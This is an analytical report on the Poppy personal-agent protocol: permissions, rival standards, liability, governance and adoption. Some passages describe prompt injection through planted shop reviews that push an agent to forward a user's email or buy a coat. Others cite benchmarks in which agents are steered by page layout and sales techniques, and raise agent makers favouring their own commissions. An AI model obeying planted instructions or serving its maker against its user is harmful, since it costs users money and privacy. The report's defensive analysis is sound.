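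The one-in-a-hundred rate is only an assumption, and failures on real pages are not independent. If an agent is fooled by one planted review, it will probably be fooled by copies of it elsewhere on the same site. Failures then cluster, so at the same average rate, more visits have no failures and the remaining visits have several.

A company's scopes limit damage only at that company. Even at a shop where Atlas is only a guest, someone could plant a review with instructions to forward the user's private email, and Atlas might have access to that email. The shop's scopes don't restrict what Atlas can do in the email account. An agent's maker can reduce this risk by separating tasks, so that software has no access to the user's email while it reads jacket reviews.

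### Taking the first offer from a company's agent

A company agent doesn't need to deceive anyone to get a good deal for the company. It may only need to answer quickly.

In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, each customer's agent had to find a business that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. The agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Besides the models in the manipulation test, the researchers tried GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

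When a perfect search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model tested for the effect of offer order chose the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted nearly all the manipulation, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

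When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5, although the researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

Negotiation adds further risks. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a simulated bargaining experiment in which sellers' agents got higher prices when they were instructed to anchor, meaning to start with a figure that pulls the rest of the discussion towards it. It also cites a test of framing in which GPT-4 admitted 78% of imaginary candidates when the prompt was about rejecting people, and 37.5% when it was about admitting them. A company's agent might similarly get a different answer by asking "Is there any reason not to renew?" instead of "Would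 you like to renew?"

An agent can also reveal too much about its user. If Atlas tells a furniture shop that its user will pay up to $900 for a sofa, the shop has little reason to offer one for $700. Atlas needs no account permission to share this figure, because it comes from the user.

Some companies will have a financial interest in what the customer decides. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* reports that Synchrony, a consumer lender, is exploring how personal agents could find products that suit a customer's spending power and Synchrony's own financing. This could help customers avoid purchases they can't afford. But a lender earns money when people borrow, so an agent should also check the price of paying in full and the cost of credit elsewhere.

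Poppy helps with part of this. In draft 0.1, company agents can send offers as structured data, which lets ordinary software compare them. Requiring the customer's approval lets them refuse a poor offer. But the protocol connects an agent to one company at a time, and its maker decides whether the agent collects three offers or stops after one.

### How a shop's layout changes what an agent buys

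Shops have long put some products where customers will notice them first. This also affects AI agents, though not always in the way it affects people.

Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight types of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomized positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each separately. All three models favoured the top row of the page but different columns. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini.

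The researchers then had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to agents, without inventing features. This made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest the effect was sometimes large. One phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share when Gemini was the buyer.

The agents still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" label when an API gave them a plain list of product data without images instead of web pages. Telling them to ignore position had little effect. This matters for Poppy because an agent using a shop's API still gets products in whatever order the shop chooses.

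The CAVEAT benchmark from Li and colleagues is harder and tests more recent models. It has nine imitation marketplaces, including ones for groceries, short-term lodging and general shopping. In each of its 52 standard tasks, exactly one of about 70 products is best for the user. Each model attempted every task three times in a neutral marketplace and three times in a marketplace that had the same products and prices but used eight common sales techniques to promote products other than the best one.

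Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, did best and still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The researchers also tried the techniques one at a time on that model in the general shop:

| Techniques in use | Share of purchases that were the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
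| Showing the full price only late in the process | 83.3% |
| Ranking favoured products higher | 75.0% |
| Giving sponsored products prominent places | 63.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

More reasoning raised the last figure to 90.0%. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol on the high reasoning setting found the best product in 90% of attempts when the shop was neutral and in none of 50 attempts when it wasn't. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something that met the user's basic requirements.

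CAVEAT is evidence of how much an agent's choice can depend on the shop's presentation when the shop and the user want different things. It doesn't show that agents make bad purchases 83% of the time in ordinary shopping. Its marketplaces never promoted the best product, as real shops sometimes do, and it counted choosing the second-best laptop as a failure, just like choosing the worst.

Agents may distrust advertisements a little, but a position near the top more than makes up for it. Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of a "Sponsored" label separately from the product's position, and found that the label reduced a 10% chance of selling to between 7.9% and 8.9%. When Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored place near the top, purchases of it rose from none in 60 attempts to 48.

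Better agent software can recover much of the loss. In one version, the agent wrote down the user's aims before browsing and checked its decision against them before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the large catalogue from zero to 80%. With the same method, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% on standard tasks, and 22.9% after extra training. Where an API returns all the relevant products, an agent's maker can also use ordinary code to sort them by price, so that the order in which they were listed doesn't affect the choice.

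A shop can promote products in all these ways without breaking any of Poppy's permissions. The protocol lets companies choose which interfaces and information to offer, and a scope such as `orders:read` doesn't require them to rank products neutrally.

### When the agent's maker has its own interests

The maker of a personal agent might earn commissions from some shops, sell advertising or run its own marketplace, so it could profit when the agent doesn't pick the best option for the user. Neely raised this on 9 October and noted that Sierra's announcement covered companies' access and visibility in more detail than conflicts between an agent and its customer.

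Under Poppy, a company can tell which agent is visiting, but it can't tell from that how the agent's maker earns money. Approval helps only a little, because a customer who approves a $180 jacket doesn't see the $150 one the agent left out.

Outsiders would also struggle to prove favouritism from purchases alone. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time, even though no commission was involved. An update to Gemini also moved its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. A sudden change in what an agent buys could therefore come from a new business deal or from a new version of its model.

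Researchers have begun to test directly whether an agent stays loyal to its user when other parties are involved. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), itself a test of personal agents, names two such tests, PrincipalBench and SocialReasoning-Bench. Agent makers could also publish their commissions and let users see which options the agent rejected.

Another concern is the agent maker's interest in data. Neely points out that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see, and could use them to target advertising or charge customers different prices. Poppy's separate identifiers for each company don't hide these patterns from the agent's maker.

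Early users have complained about what happens to their data when they leave. Bhatia was uncomfortable to learn that disconnecting Gmail from Instinct doesn't delete the emails and other information the agent has already stored. According to reports that Bhatia cites, users have to request deletion separately through a dashboard. Similarly, revoking access under Poppy stops Atlas from fetching new orders from Manzanita, but it can't remove old ones from the systems of Atlas's maker. A user who wants to withdraw completely has to revoke the agent's access at each company and ask its maker to delete the data it has stored.

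### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

A protocol can set rules for access, but as Neely argues, it doesn't by itself determine who is responsible for an agent's errors. Poppy's publishers are unlikely to pay for them, because they released it under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that offers the material without warranties and limits its contributors' liability. Responsibility therefore depends on ordinary law and on the terms users accept from the agent's maker, the company and the card issuer.

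The company is in the weakest position if its server allowed something the customer hadn't permitted. For example, if a customer granted only `orders:read` and the shop still let the agent return a jacket, the shop failed to apply its own rule.

If an agent makes a mistake within its permissions, the user is more likely to bear the loss, at least at first. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so a customer can't assume that an order is void because an agent placed it. The shop's normal returns policy may reduce the loss on a jacket to the cost of postage, but the user could lose the whole fare on a non-refundable flight.

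Card protection may not cover such a mistake. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gave the agent a card and told it to shop may have trouble arguing that it lacked authority. The user could still try to recover the money from the agent's maker, but the maker's terms may limit how much it will pay.

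If a company's agent makes a false promise, the customer has a better case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, and the passenger had read the chatbot's answer directly. A company might argue that a personal agent misunderstood a correct answer, so the agent should keep the original messages.

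The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool, but that doesn't settle these questions. The court was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers under anti-hacking laws, not who should pay for a mistaken order.

Losses from prompt injection are even harder to assign. If a stranger's review on a shop's website tricks an agent into buying a $400 coat, the stranger is to blame but may be impossible to find. The shop could say the agent should have ignored the review, and the agent's maker could say the shop shouldn't have published it. Until a court ruling or a contract settles which of them is liable, the user is left with a $400 charge to dispute.

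## Choosing between this protocol and the others

A company that wants to serve personal agents has at least eight standards to consider, and none yet covers every step from an agent's first visit to the final payment. The independent tracker poppy.md sorts them by four questions that a visiting agent raises. It describes this grouping as its own reading, not an official model, and predicts that some of the standards will merge or fall out of use.

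| Question | Standard | Main backers | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa and Cloudflare | 14 October 2025 | Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had joined by June 2026 |
| | Web Bot Auth | Engineers at Cloudflare and Google | 2025 | IETF draft |
| Who sent it, and what may it do? | Poppy | Sierra and Meta | 6 October 2026 | Version 1.0 since mid-November |
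| | PACT | Decagon and Instinct | 6 October 2026 | Contribution to Poppy's working group |
| How do requests travel? | MCP | Anthropic | November 2024 | In wide use |
| | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | April 2025 | Linux Foundation project |
| How does it shop and pay? | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | 29 September 2025 | Launched with a checkout in ChatGPT |
| | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, with Shopify and retailers | 11 January 2026 | Shopify offers it to agent developers |

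At an IETF meeting in July 2026, engineers from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei warned that agent systems could fragment without shared protocols, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. As a rough illustration, if 10 agents and 1,000 companies each made separate arrangements, they would need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of them. With one standard, each agent and company would implement it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. If everyone supported three rival standards, the total would be 3,030, which is wasteful but far better than having no standard. It would be worse than this duplication if each company picked only one standard and many agents couldn't use the one it picked.

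### Identifying the agent with a signature

Websites traditionally recognise software by its user-agent string, which anyone can copy or leave out. Web Bot Auth adds a signature to each request:

1. The agent's maker publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the website's domain and has an expiry time.
3. The website, or a service such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

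TAP uses the same signing method and adds features for shopping. The signature covers the page as well as the domain, and a label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Each signature contains a value that works only once, so a thief can't reuse the signature. The agent can also send payment details and information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer. Visa vets the agents and keeps a directory of their keys.

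According to Dina, Visa connected its system to ChatGPT in June so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants. That is roughly the number of places that accept Visa cards, so it isn't a count of merchants that check TAP signatures.

### Carrying requests and taking payment

MCP and A2A define how requests are sent. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. A2A lets two agents work together. Each agent publishes a card, a file that describes its skills and how to sign in. Another agent can then send it a task that stays open for days while the two agents exchange messages.

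A2A can also alert an agent when something changes, a feature that Poppy was still planning on 18 November. A company that already runs an A2A agent may therefore be reluctant to build a second connection for Poppy. In draft 0.1, the `agent` entry in poppy.json specifies the type of conversation, which could allow A2A, but Manzanita's file uses Poppy's own type.

ACP handles the checkout. The agent asks the shop to create an order, and the shop returns the items, delivery options and total. Once the buyer approves, the agent sends a payment token that works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token and remains the seller.

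UCP covers more of the shopping process. A shop lists the functions it supports, such as checkout or order tracking, in a file published at a fixed address. The agent compares this with its own list and uses the functions both support. UCP can also link the buyer's account at the shop through OAuth.

UCP therefore has its own version of both poppy.json and Poppy's sign-in. In October, poppy.md predicted that retailers would need both standards because they covered different parts of a visit. Version 1.0 of Poppy has since added the commerce extension, which covers baskets, delivery and returns, as UCP does. Shopify helped write both standards, which may keep them compatible, but a shop could still have to describe its returns service twice. The choice is easier outside retail, because a task such as categorising last month's bank spending requires an account and permissions but not a shopping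 basket.

### What became of PACT

Decagon announced PACT, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol, with Instinct on the same day that Sierra and Meta announced Poppy. Instinct was a partner in both. Decagon competes with Sierra in selling customer-service agents to companies.

PACT and Poppy address the same problem. According to poppy.md, the main difference in scope is that PACT covers dealings between two agents, while Poppy also covers APIs and web pages. If a customer asks when some boots will arrive, a shop using PACT would have its company agent answer, but a shop using Poppy could return the date through an API, without paying for an AI model to hold a conversation. PACT's narrower scope suits Decagon, whose product is the company agent, but PACT would be of little use to a company with a good API and no agent.

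The rivalry was short. Decagon joined Poppy's working group, and by 11 October poppy.md described PACT as an input to that group rather than a competitor, "at least on paper". Decagon's blog lists no later headline about PACT up to 3 December. Instead, the company has promoted products for dealing with personal agents, including one that detects them and gives them a dedicated channel, with permissions the company controls.

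One of these products, the Personal Agent Gateway, connects the car-rental company Hertz to Muse. Decagon announced the connection on 13 November, the same day that Sierra announced Poppy was enabled for all Muse users. The timing suggests that the gateway uses Poppy, but doesn't prove it. A company that buys such a gateway may never have to choose a protocol itself, but it should still ask which versions of Poppy, if any, the gateway supports and whether other agents can use the gateway.

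PACT now looks more like a contribution to Poppy than a separate option, so a company starting today has little reason to build for it alone.

A stronger alternative could come from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. One of its working groups is developing ways for users to delegate actions to AI agents, with clear boundaries between the user's actions and the agent's. When the group launched, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and one of its vice-chairs came from Amazon, which has blocked Muse. If the group produces a standard that these companies adopt, Poppy may have to support it.

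### Other protocols with the same initials

Two unrelated internet drafts are also called PACT. The April *PACT* by G. Valverde is a set of rules for using OAuth with AI agents, including limits on how often an agent can use a permission and stricter approval for riskier actions. The September *PACT* by L. Sharma proposes a signed contract that states who is liable when an agent fails to deliver. Sharma argues that existing standards let agents prove their identity, receive authority, keep records and move money, but don't make anyone pay for such a failure. Neither Poppy nor the shopping protocols settle who is liable.

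Poppy's full name causes similar confusion. Developers sometimes shorten Personal Agent Protocol to PAP, as Charles does. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) uses the same initials for an unrelated design. In that design, a key on the user's device signs a mandate, which states what an agent may do, what it may reveal and when its permission ends. The agent also uses a new identifier for each session, so that a company can't link one visit to the next. But under draft 0.1 of Poppy, a company sees the same identifier each time.

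The IETF lists Baur's draft as an individual submission, which means the organisation has not endorsed it. The draft expires on 31 December 2026 unless Baur renews it.

### Poppy compared with the Trusted Agent Protocol

Poppy and TAP both let a shop check an agent's identity, but Poppy also lets the shop check what the customer has allowed the agent to do. Suppose Atlas wants to exchange a customer's jacket. With TAP, Manzanita can confirm that the visitor is Atlas and that Visa has vetted it. Atlas may also send information that helps Manzanita find the customer's account. None of this shows that the customer has allowed Atlas to change an order. With Poppy, the customer signs in and grants that permission, and Manzanita's server can enforce it.

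TAP has an advantage when a shop meets an unfamiliar agent. Under Poppy, a valid signature can connect the agent to its maker's domain, but anyone can register a domain and write an agent, so the shop still has to decide whether to trust the maker. Under TAP, Visa's vetting gives the shop some help with that decision, particularly if the shop is too small to investigate agents itself.

The drawback is some dependence on Visa. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that uses a different payment system, could still reach them. A shop that admits only agents in Visa's directory may exclude a reliable agent from a small developer. It could reduce this problem by using the directory as one source of evidence and letting other signed agents do harmless things, such as searching for products.

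TAP can also help agents reach a shop's Poppy connection. Many websites pay a service to block automated traffic, and its filter might reject Atlas when it tries to fetch poppy.json. Agents then couldn't use the shop's Poppy connection, even if it worked. The shop can set the filter to let everyone read that file, or to admit agents with valid Web Bot Auth or TAP signatures.

poppy.md concludes that the two standards have similar purposes but different mechanisms, and that a business may have to check both. If it does, it should also compare the results. The signature on a web request and the statement that opens a Poppy session should come from the same maker. If they don't, someone may be combining one agent's signature with another agent's credentials.

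### What Poppy adds to OAuth and MCP

Much of Poppy comes from existing standards, so for some purposes a company could use OAuth and MCP on their own. MCP already has rules for signing in through OAuth. An MCP server tells an agent which sign-in server to use, and the user approves access on the company's page. Since November 2025, an agent can also identify itself with the address of a file that describes it, so the company doesn't have to register it beforehand.

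| | OAuth with MCP | Poppy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The address of an MCP server | The company's ordinary domain |
| Guest access | Depends on the server | Every session starts this way in draft 0.1 and can continue after sign-in |
| Sign-in | On the company's page | On the company's page, with a code, or through the agent (draft 0.1) |
| Protection for stolen tokens | Usually short expiry times | DPoP in draft 0.1, except for connections through MCP |
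| Routes | MCP tools | APIs, including MCP, plus web pages and the company agent |
| Hints about risky actions | For each tool | For each scope in version 1.0 |

The starting point matters most when an agent has never dealt with a company. A user probably knows a shop's name or has its domain in an old email, but is unlikely to know the address of its MCP server. The agent can use poppy.json to find the server from the domain.

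The other large difference is that a Poppy session covers several routes. Suppose an agent uses an MCP tool to look up an internet bill, then needs to dispute a charge with an employee. Under Poppy, it can do so in the same session. With OAuth and MCP alone, the company has to build its own connection between the tool, its website and its customer-service system.

MCP's hints are more precise because they apply to individual tools. MCP can mark "view booking" as harmless and "cancel booking" as destructive, even if both tools use the same permission. The hints in Poppy's version 1.0 example apply to a whole scope, so an agent that uses MCP tools through Poppy should read both sets.

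A company that offers only a few MCP tools and whose users already know where to find them would gain little from Poppy, particularly as draft 0.1 doesn't use DPoP for MCP connections. Poppy is more useful when customers bring agents the company hasn't dealt with before, or when one task involves both an API and the website.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a Manzanita customer asks Atlas for a warmer jacket in the same size as their last one, for no more than $200, and Atlas finds one for $180. Suppose also that the shop supports every standard in the table.

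| Step | Standard | When the shop could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas gets through the shop's traffic filter | Web Bot Auth or TAP | The filter already admits unknown agents |
| Atlas searches for jackets as a guest | Poppy or UCP | Atlas uses the public web pages |
| The customer signs in and lets Atlas see past orders | Poppy | The customer tells Atlas the size |
| Atlas puts the jacket in a basket | UCP or ACP, possibly through MCP | Atlas uses the website |
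| The customer approves the order and pays | UCP or ACP, with a payment service | The customer pays on the website |
| Atlas checks when the jacket will arrive | Poppy or UCP | The shop sends tracking emails |

The shop needs two standards when Atlas both uses the customer's account and pays without going through the website's checkout. Poppy can let Atlas see past orders, while UCP or ACP completes the purchase. UCP's account linking could sometimes replace Poppy, if the shop and the agent both support it and it gives access to past orders. UCP or ACP alone is enough if the customer buys as a guest. The shop needs neither when the customer signs in through Poppy and pays on the website.

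Using the two standards together can cause problems because each has its own permission. Atlas might obtain a payment token for up to $200, to leave room for delivery. The customer then approves a total of $180, but the jacket sells out and Manzanita substitutes one for $195. The token would still allow the charge. To prevent this, Manzanita's software has to compare the charge with the exact total the customer approved and, if they differ, ask the customer to approve the new total.

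Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this gap by having the user sign the terms of a purchase. Google has contributed it as a starting point for payment specifications to a second FIDO Alliance group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. A shop that wants signed approvals soon may get them from AP2 before Poppy adds its own.

Poppy, TAP and Web Bot Auth only help with agents that identify themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser, where a company may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore recommends checking signatures and permissions when an agent provides them. For anything important, a company should also have limits that apply whether a person or an agent is acting, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and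 a way to undo the action.

### What suits a small shop, a bank and an airline

A small shop should usually use whatever its e-commerce platform provides. Shopify, for example, automatically publishes a Poppy file and provides UCP tools for searching and buying. The merchant's main job is to check that the returns policy and stock levels are correct, because agents will act on them.

A small shop with its own website can wait before building anything. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) observes that browser-using agents can attempt a purchase on any site they can load, with no work by the merchant. An API checkout requires the merchant to take part. The shop could start by making sure that its traffic filter doesn't block signed agents and that its guest checkout works without a pop-up in the way. These sales may be worth having, since shopping was the most common use of Muse and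 purchases averaged more than $200, according to Meta figures reported in Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026). If agents often abandon their baskets, a commerce protocol would be the next step. Poppy makes more sense once customers start sending agents to track orders and arrange returns.

A bank needs Poppy's permissions more than a way for agents to shop. It should start with read-only access to balances and transactions, and offer only direct sign-in so that agents never handle banking passwords. In draft 0.1, an ordinary API is safer than an MCP server for sensitive data because the API has DPoP. A bank using version 1.0 should check whether that difference remains. For transfers, the bank should follow Loosemore's advice and confirm the exact amount and recipient with the customer through its own app. It can leave UCP and ACP for later, although a bank that issues Visa cards may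 encounter TAP through its card business.

Poppy doesn't replace financial regulation either. In the EU and Britain, companies that access people's payment accounts on their behalf generally need authorisation from a regulator, even when the customer has approved the access in Poppy.

An airline has the strongest case for combining standards. Poppy suits an airline because one disrupted flight can involve several routes. MCP or OpenAPI can handle searches and routine changes, and Web Bot Auth helps the airline tell known agents from anonymous software that copies its fares.

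The airline can take payment through its existing checkout for now. UCP and ACP began with shop purchases, and an airline ticket has fare rules, passenger names and seats that don't fit easily into an ordinary shopping basket. If the airline already has an A2A agent, it could keep using it for hotel and car-rental partners while it adds Poppy for passengers. Before it opens bookings to agents, it should test that repeating a request through a second route doesn't book a second seat or create a second charge.

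## Checking who uses the protocol and who controls it

Whether Poppy is worth adopting depends partly on how many companies and agents already use it. Announcements make this hard to judge because they tend to mix four different things:

- **Partnership:** Sierra names the company as a design partner. The company may have tested a draft or only commented on one.
- **A published file:** The company has a poppy.json at the fixed address. Anyone can check this in a browser.
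- **Working functions:** A customer's agent can do something there, such as find an order. Checking this takes an agent and usually an account.
- **Completed tasks:** Customers have used agents to get things done there. Only the company and the agents' makers know how often.

A company can publish a file with little behind it, or offer a function that nobody uses.

### What the named adopters offer

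On 13 November, Sierra said version 1.0 was enabled for all Muse users and every Shopify merchant, and was "live with multiple design partners". *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* identifies these partners as Mercury, Turkish Airlines and Synchrony.

| | Named partner | Published file | Working functions | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Yes | Yes, for every shop | Depend on the shop | No figures |
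| Mercury | Yes | Yes | Balances, transactions, receipts, transfer requests | No figures |
| Turkish Airlines | Yes | Not in Park's check | Fares, flight status, bookings, upgrade searches | No figures |
| Synchrony | Yes | Not in Park's check | None announced | No figures |
| Muse | Meta co-leads the protocol | Reads files rather than publishing one | Looks for Poppy on each site it visits | No figures |

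Shopify accounts for by far the most files. Its merchants are in more than 175 countries, according to the Taiwanese news report *個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026). But the merchants did nothing to get these files, so the total reflects Shopify's size, not how many merchants want to deal with agents. Lane makes a similar point in the title *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*. A shop with accurate stock levels and automated returns may serve an agent well, while another on the same platform may still handle every return by email despite having a file.

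Among the companies, the evidence is strongest for Mercury. Park opened Mercury's file on 17 November, and Mercury describes specific functions, including the approval rules for transfers. But Park checked only the file, and the list of functions comes from the announcement.

Turkish Airlines offers useful functions too, but members of its loyalty scheme still can't buy an upgrade without leaving the conversation.

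Accounts differ on how far Synchrony has gone. 葉 reports that the lender is testing ways for agents to help customers find products, arrange instalments and collect rewards across more than 500,000 physical locations. Park notes that Sierra lists Synchrony among the adopters but says only that the lender is exploring the idea. Park's reading is safer because it follows Sierra's wording. The 500,000 figure counts places where people can already use Synchrony's credit, not places where an agent can use Poppy.

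Muse matters because the file is useless unless an agent reads it. Sierra's announcement names no other agent with Poppy switched on. Instinct and OpenAI are partners, but their agents may not look for the file.

### Why there are no good usage figures

Neither Sierra nor Meta appears to have published how many customers have signed in through Poppy or how many tasks their agents have completed. That isn't surprising three weeks after version 1.0, but it means outsiders can count little besides files and partners.

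Older standards have the same problem. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page from AgentMarketIndex, notes that no registry of MCP servers publishes usage. On 5 December, the site listed 78,140 servers and could find download counts for only 24,806 of them. Among the 200 most downloaded, ten servers accounted for 76.6% of the downloads. A long list of participants can therefore hide that most of the activity involves a few of them. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since a developer may install a program once and never run it, or run it a million times.

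Counting published files can overstate how many companies use a protocol. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* checked the cards that companies publish to describe their agents under Agent2Agent. It found 421 providers with a card at the right address, but only 258 of the cards (61%) conformed to the specification. A conforming card also doesn't prove that the agent responds to requests.

Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of Poppy, and Park's four files are too few to replace one.

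### From eight companies to more than 100

The announcement at Sierra Summit, Sierra's event in San Francisco, named eight companies. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists them as Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Meta's list differed slightly. poppy.md counts ten organisations by adding NiCE, a customer-service software company, and Decagon, which it lists as part of the working group.

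| Date | New partners | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 9 October | 35 | 43 to 45 |
| 13 November | 60 | 103 to 105 |

The totals agree with Sierra's statement that it had passed 100 partners, whichever launch list one starts from.

OpenAI was the most notable company to join on 9 October, alongside Cloudflare, Mastercard, Notion, Visa and Zendesk. Three days earlier, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, a short summary of a CNBC report. OpenAI's Dots compete with Muse, but Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI, also leads the work on the protocol.

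On 11 October, poppy.md found no mention of Anthropic, Google or Amazon in the partner announcements. Park's description of the November partners doesn't mention them either, but it names only seven of the 100 or so companies. So there is no sign that any of the three has joined, but a company that needs to be certain can check Sierra's full list.

Poppy can already use Anthropic's MCP, whether or not Anthropic is a partner. Google is behind UCP and Agent2Agent, so if it isn't a partner, a shop may have to support those standards as well as Poppy. Amazon has blocked Muse, which suggests that it has little interest in making access easier for other companies' agents.

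### An order of work for a company

A shop that wants to adopt Poppy could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose one task with a clear result.** Tracking an order is a good choice because it changes nothing and customers ask for it often.
2. **Check which versions customers' agents support.** For Muse, that means asking Meta. There is little point in building for a version that none of them can read.
3. **Build the guest functions.** An agent should be able to ask about delivery times or returns without signing in.
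4. **Add direct sign-in and one read-only scope.** The company's account system has to recognise the new tokens and apply their limits everywhere.
5. **Test on a private copy of the site.** The tests should include requests that the server ought to refuse.
6. **Publish the file.** The staff who answer customers should know about it beforehand, because some will get questions about what an agent did.
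7. **Add changes one at a time.** Each needs a way to show the customer the exact terms and a way to undo mistakes where possible.

An official kit for companies includes the validator. Developers can use the validator to check whether the file is malformed, but not whether a return that the company agent promised has reached the warehouse.

Datalayer's toolkit offers more support for testing. As Charles explains, it lists everything draft 0.1 requires or recommends and has a program that tests software against that list. It also includes a sample company, which a developer can run before replacing its parts with real accounts and orders. Besides the jacket exchange at Manzanita, there is an example of one company paying invoices at a bank, which may suit business software better. The toolkit needs Python 3.10 or later, or TypeScript.

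The October release of Datalayer's toolkit implements draft 0.1 of the protocol, so a company building for version 1.0 has to check whether Datalayer has updated the toolkit. Datalayer also publishes a list of unresolved security issues, which a company should read before connecting the toolkit to real accounts.

### Signs that an installation works

A company can learn most of what it needs from six tests:

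| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run the validator on the public website | The file passes there, not just on the developer's computer |
| Have an agent ask about returns as a guest | It gets the current policy without a sign-in |
| Grant read-only access, then try to return an item | The server refuses, whichever route the agent uses |
| Send the same confirmation twice | The order system shows one return |
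| Revoke the agent's access | Requests fail at once, or as soon as the session token expires |
| Complete a return with another company's agent | The return appears on the order and the refund arrives |

The last test matters because a company that tests only with its own software may build the same misunderstanding into both sides. The test also shows whether the website's traffic filter lets the agent in.

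After launch, the company should count how many visits end at each step, because the total number of sessions can look like success even when many visits fail. Suppose 1,000 agents open a session in the first month and 400 of them need the customer to sign in. If 240 customers sign in and 210 of their tasks succeed, 40% of the visits that need sign-in end there, and 12.5% of those that continue fail later. The company should then look at its sign-in page before it improves its returns API.

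It also helps to compare completed tasks with complaints and reversals, because an agent that returns 50 jackets hasn't done well if 15 of the customers wanted to keep theirs.

### What the Apache licence allows

Under Poppy's Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may copy, change and commercially use the specification for free. Contributors also grant a licence to patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. Users lose that patent licence if they sue anyone, claiming that the protocol infringes their own patents.

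The patent licence covers only what each contributor added. A design partner that tested drafts but wrote none of the text may not have granted any patent rights. Apache 2.0 was also written mainly for software, so a large company might ask its lawyers how far the patent licence protects someone who writes new software from the specification.

The right to copy the protocol's text is a limited check on whoever controls the version that popular agents use. The licence would let anyone who disliked a change by the publishers publish their own version, known as a fork. But a fork works only with agents that can read it, so if Muse kept looking for the official version, shops that moved to the fork would lose Muse's users.

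The licence doesn't grant trademark rights either, so the fork's publishers might have to rename it, even if every shop preferred it to the original.

### Who decides what changes

Sierra and Meta lead the protocol, and a working group that includes Decagon discusses it. The protocol's draft 0.1 home page names no governing body and gives no rules for voting or settling disputes. Sierra's short summaries of its three announcements don't mention a neutral foundation.

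Companies outside Sierra and Meta have had some influence. Shopify co-wrote the commerce extension, and the design partners' corrections went into version 1.0. But a partner whose correction is rejected needs to know who decided and whether it can appeal. These decisions matter because even a sensible revision can break companies' software if it is incompatible with the previous version, as 1.0 was with 0.4.

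The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a more formal arrangement. Its governance page places it in a legal entity within LF Projects, part of the Linux Foundation. Changes to the governance rules need approval from both the project's participants and LF Projects. Contributors keep the copyright in their work and normally license it under Apache 2.0. Poppy uses the same licence, but MCP has an outside organisation that can refuse changes to how the project is run.

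Agent2Agent has a technical steering committee. The A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* describes meetings on the Linux Foundation's platform, where past meetings are recorded. Participants can chat on Discord but must discuss new features and significant changes on GitHub, with enough notice for others to comment. A small company that missed a conversation can at least find the proposal and object to it.

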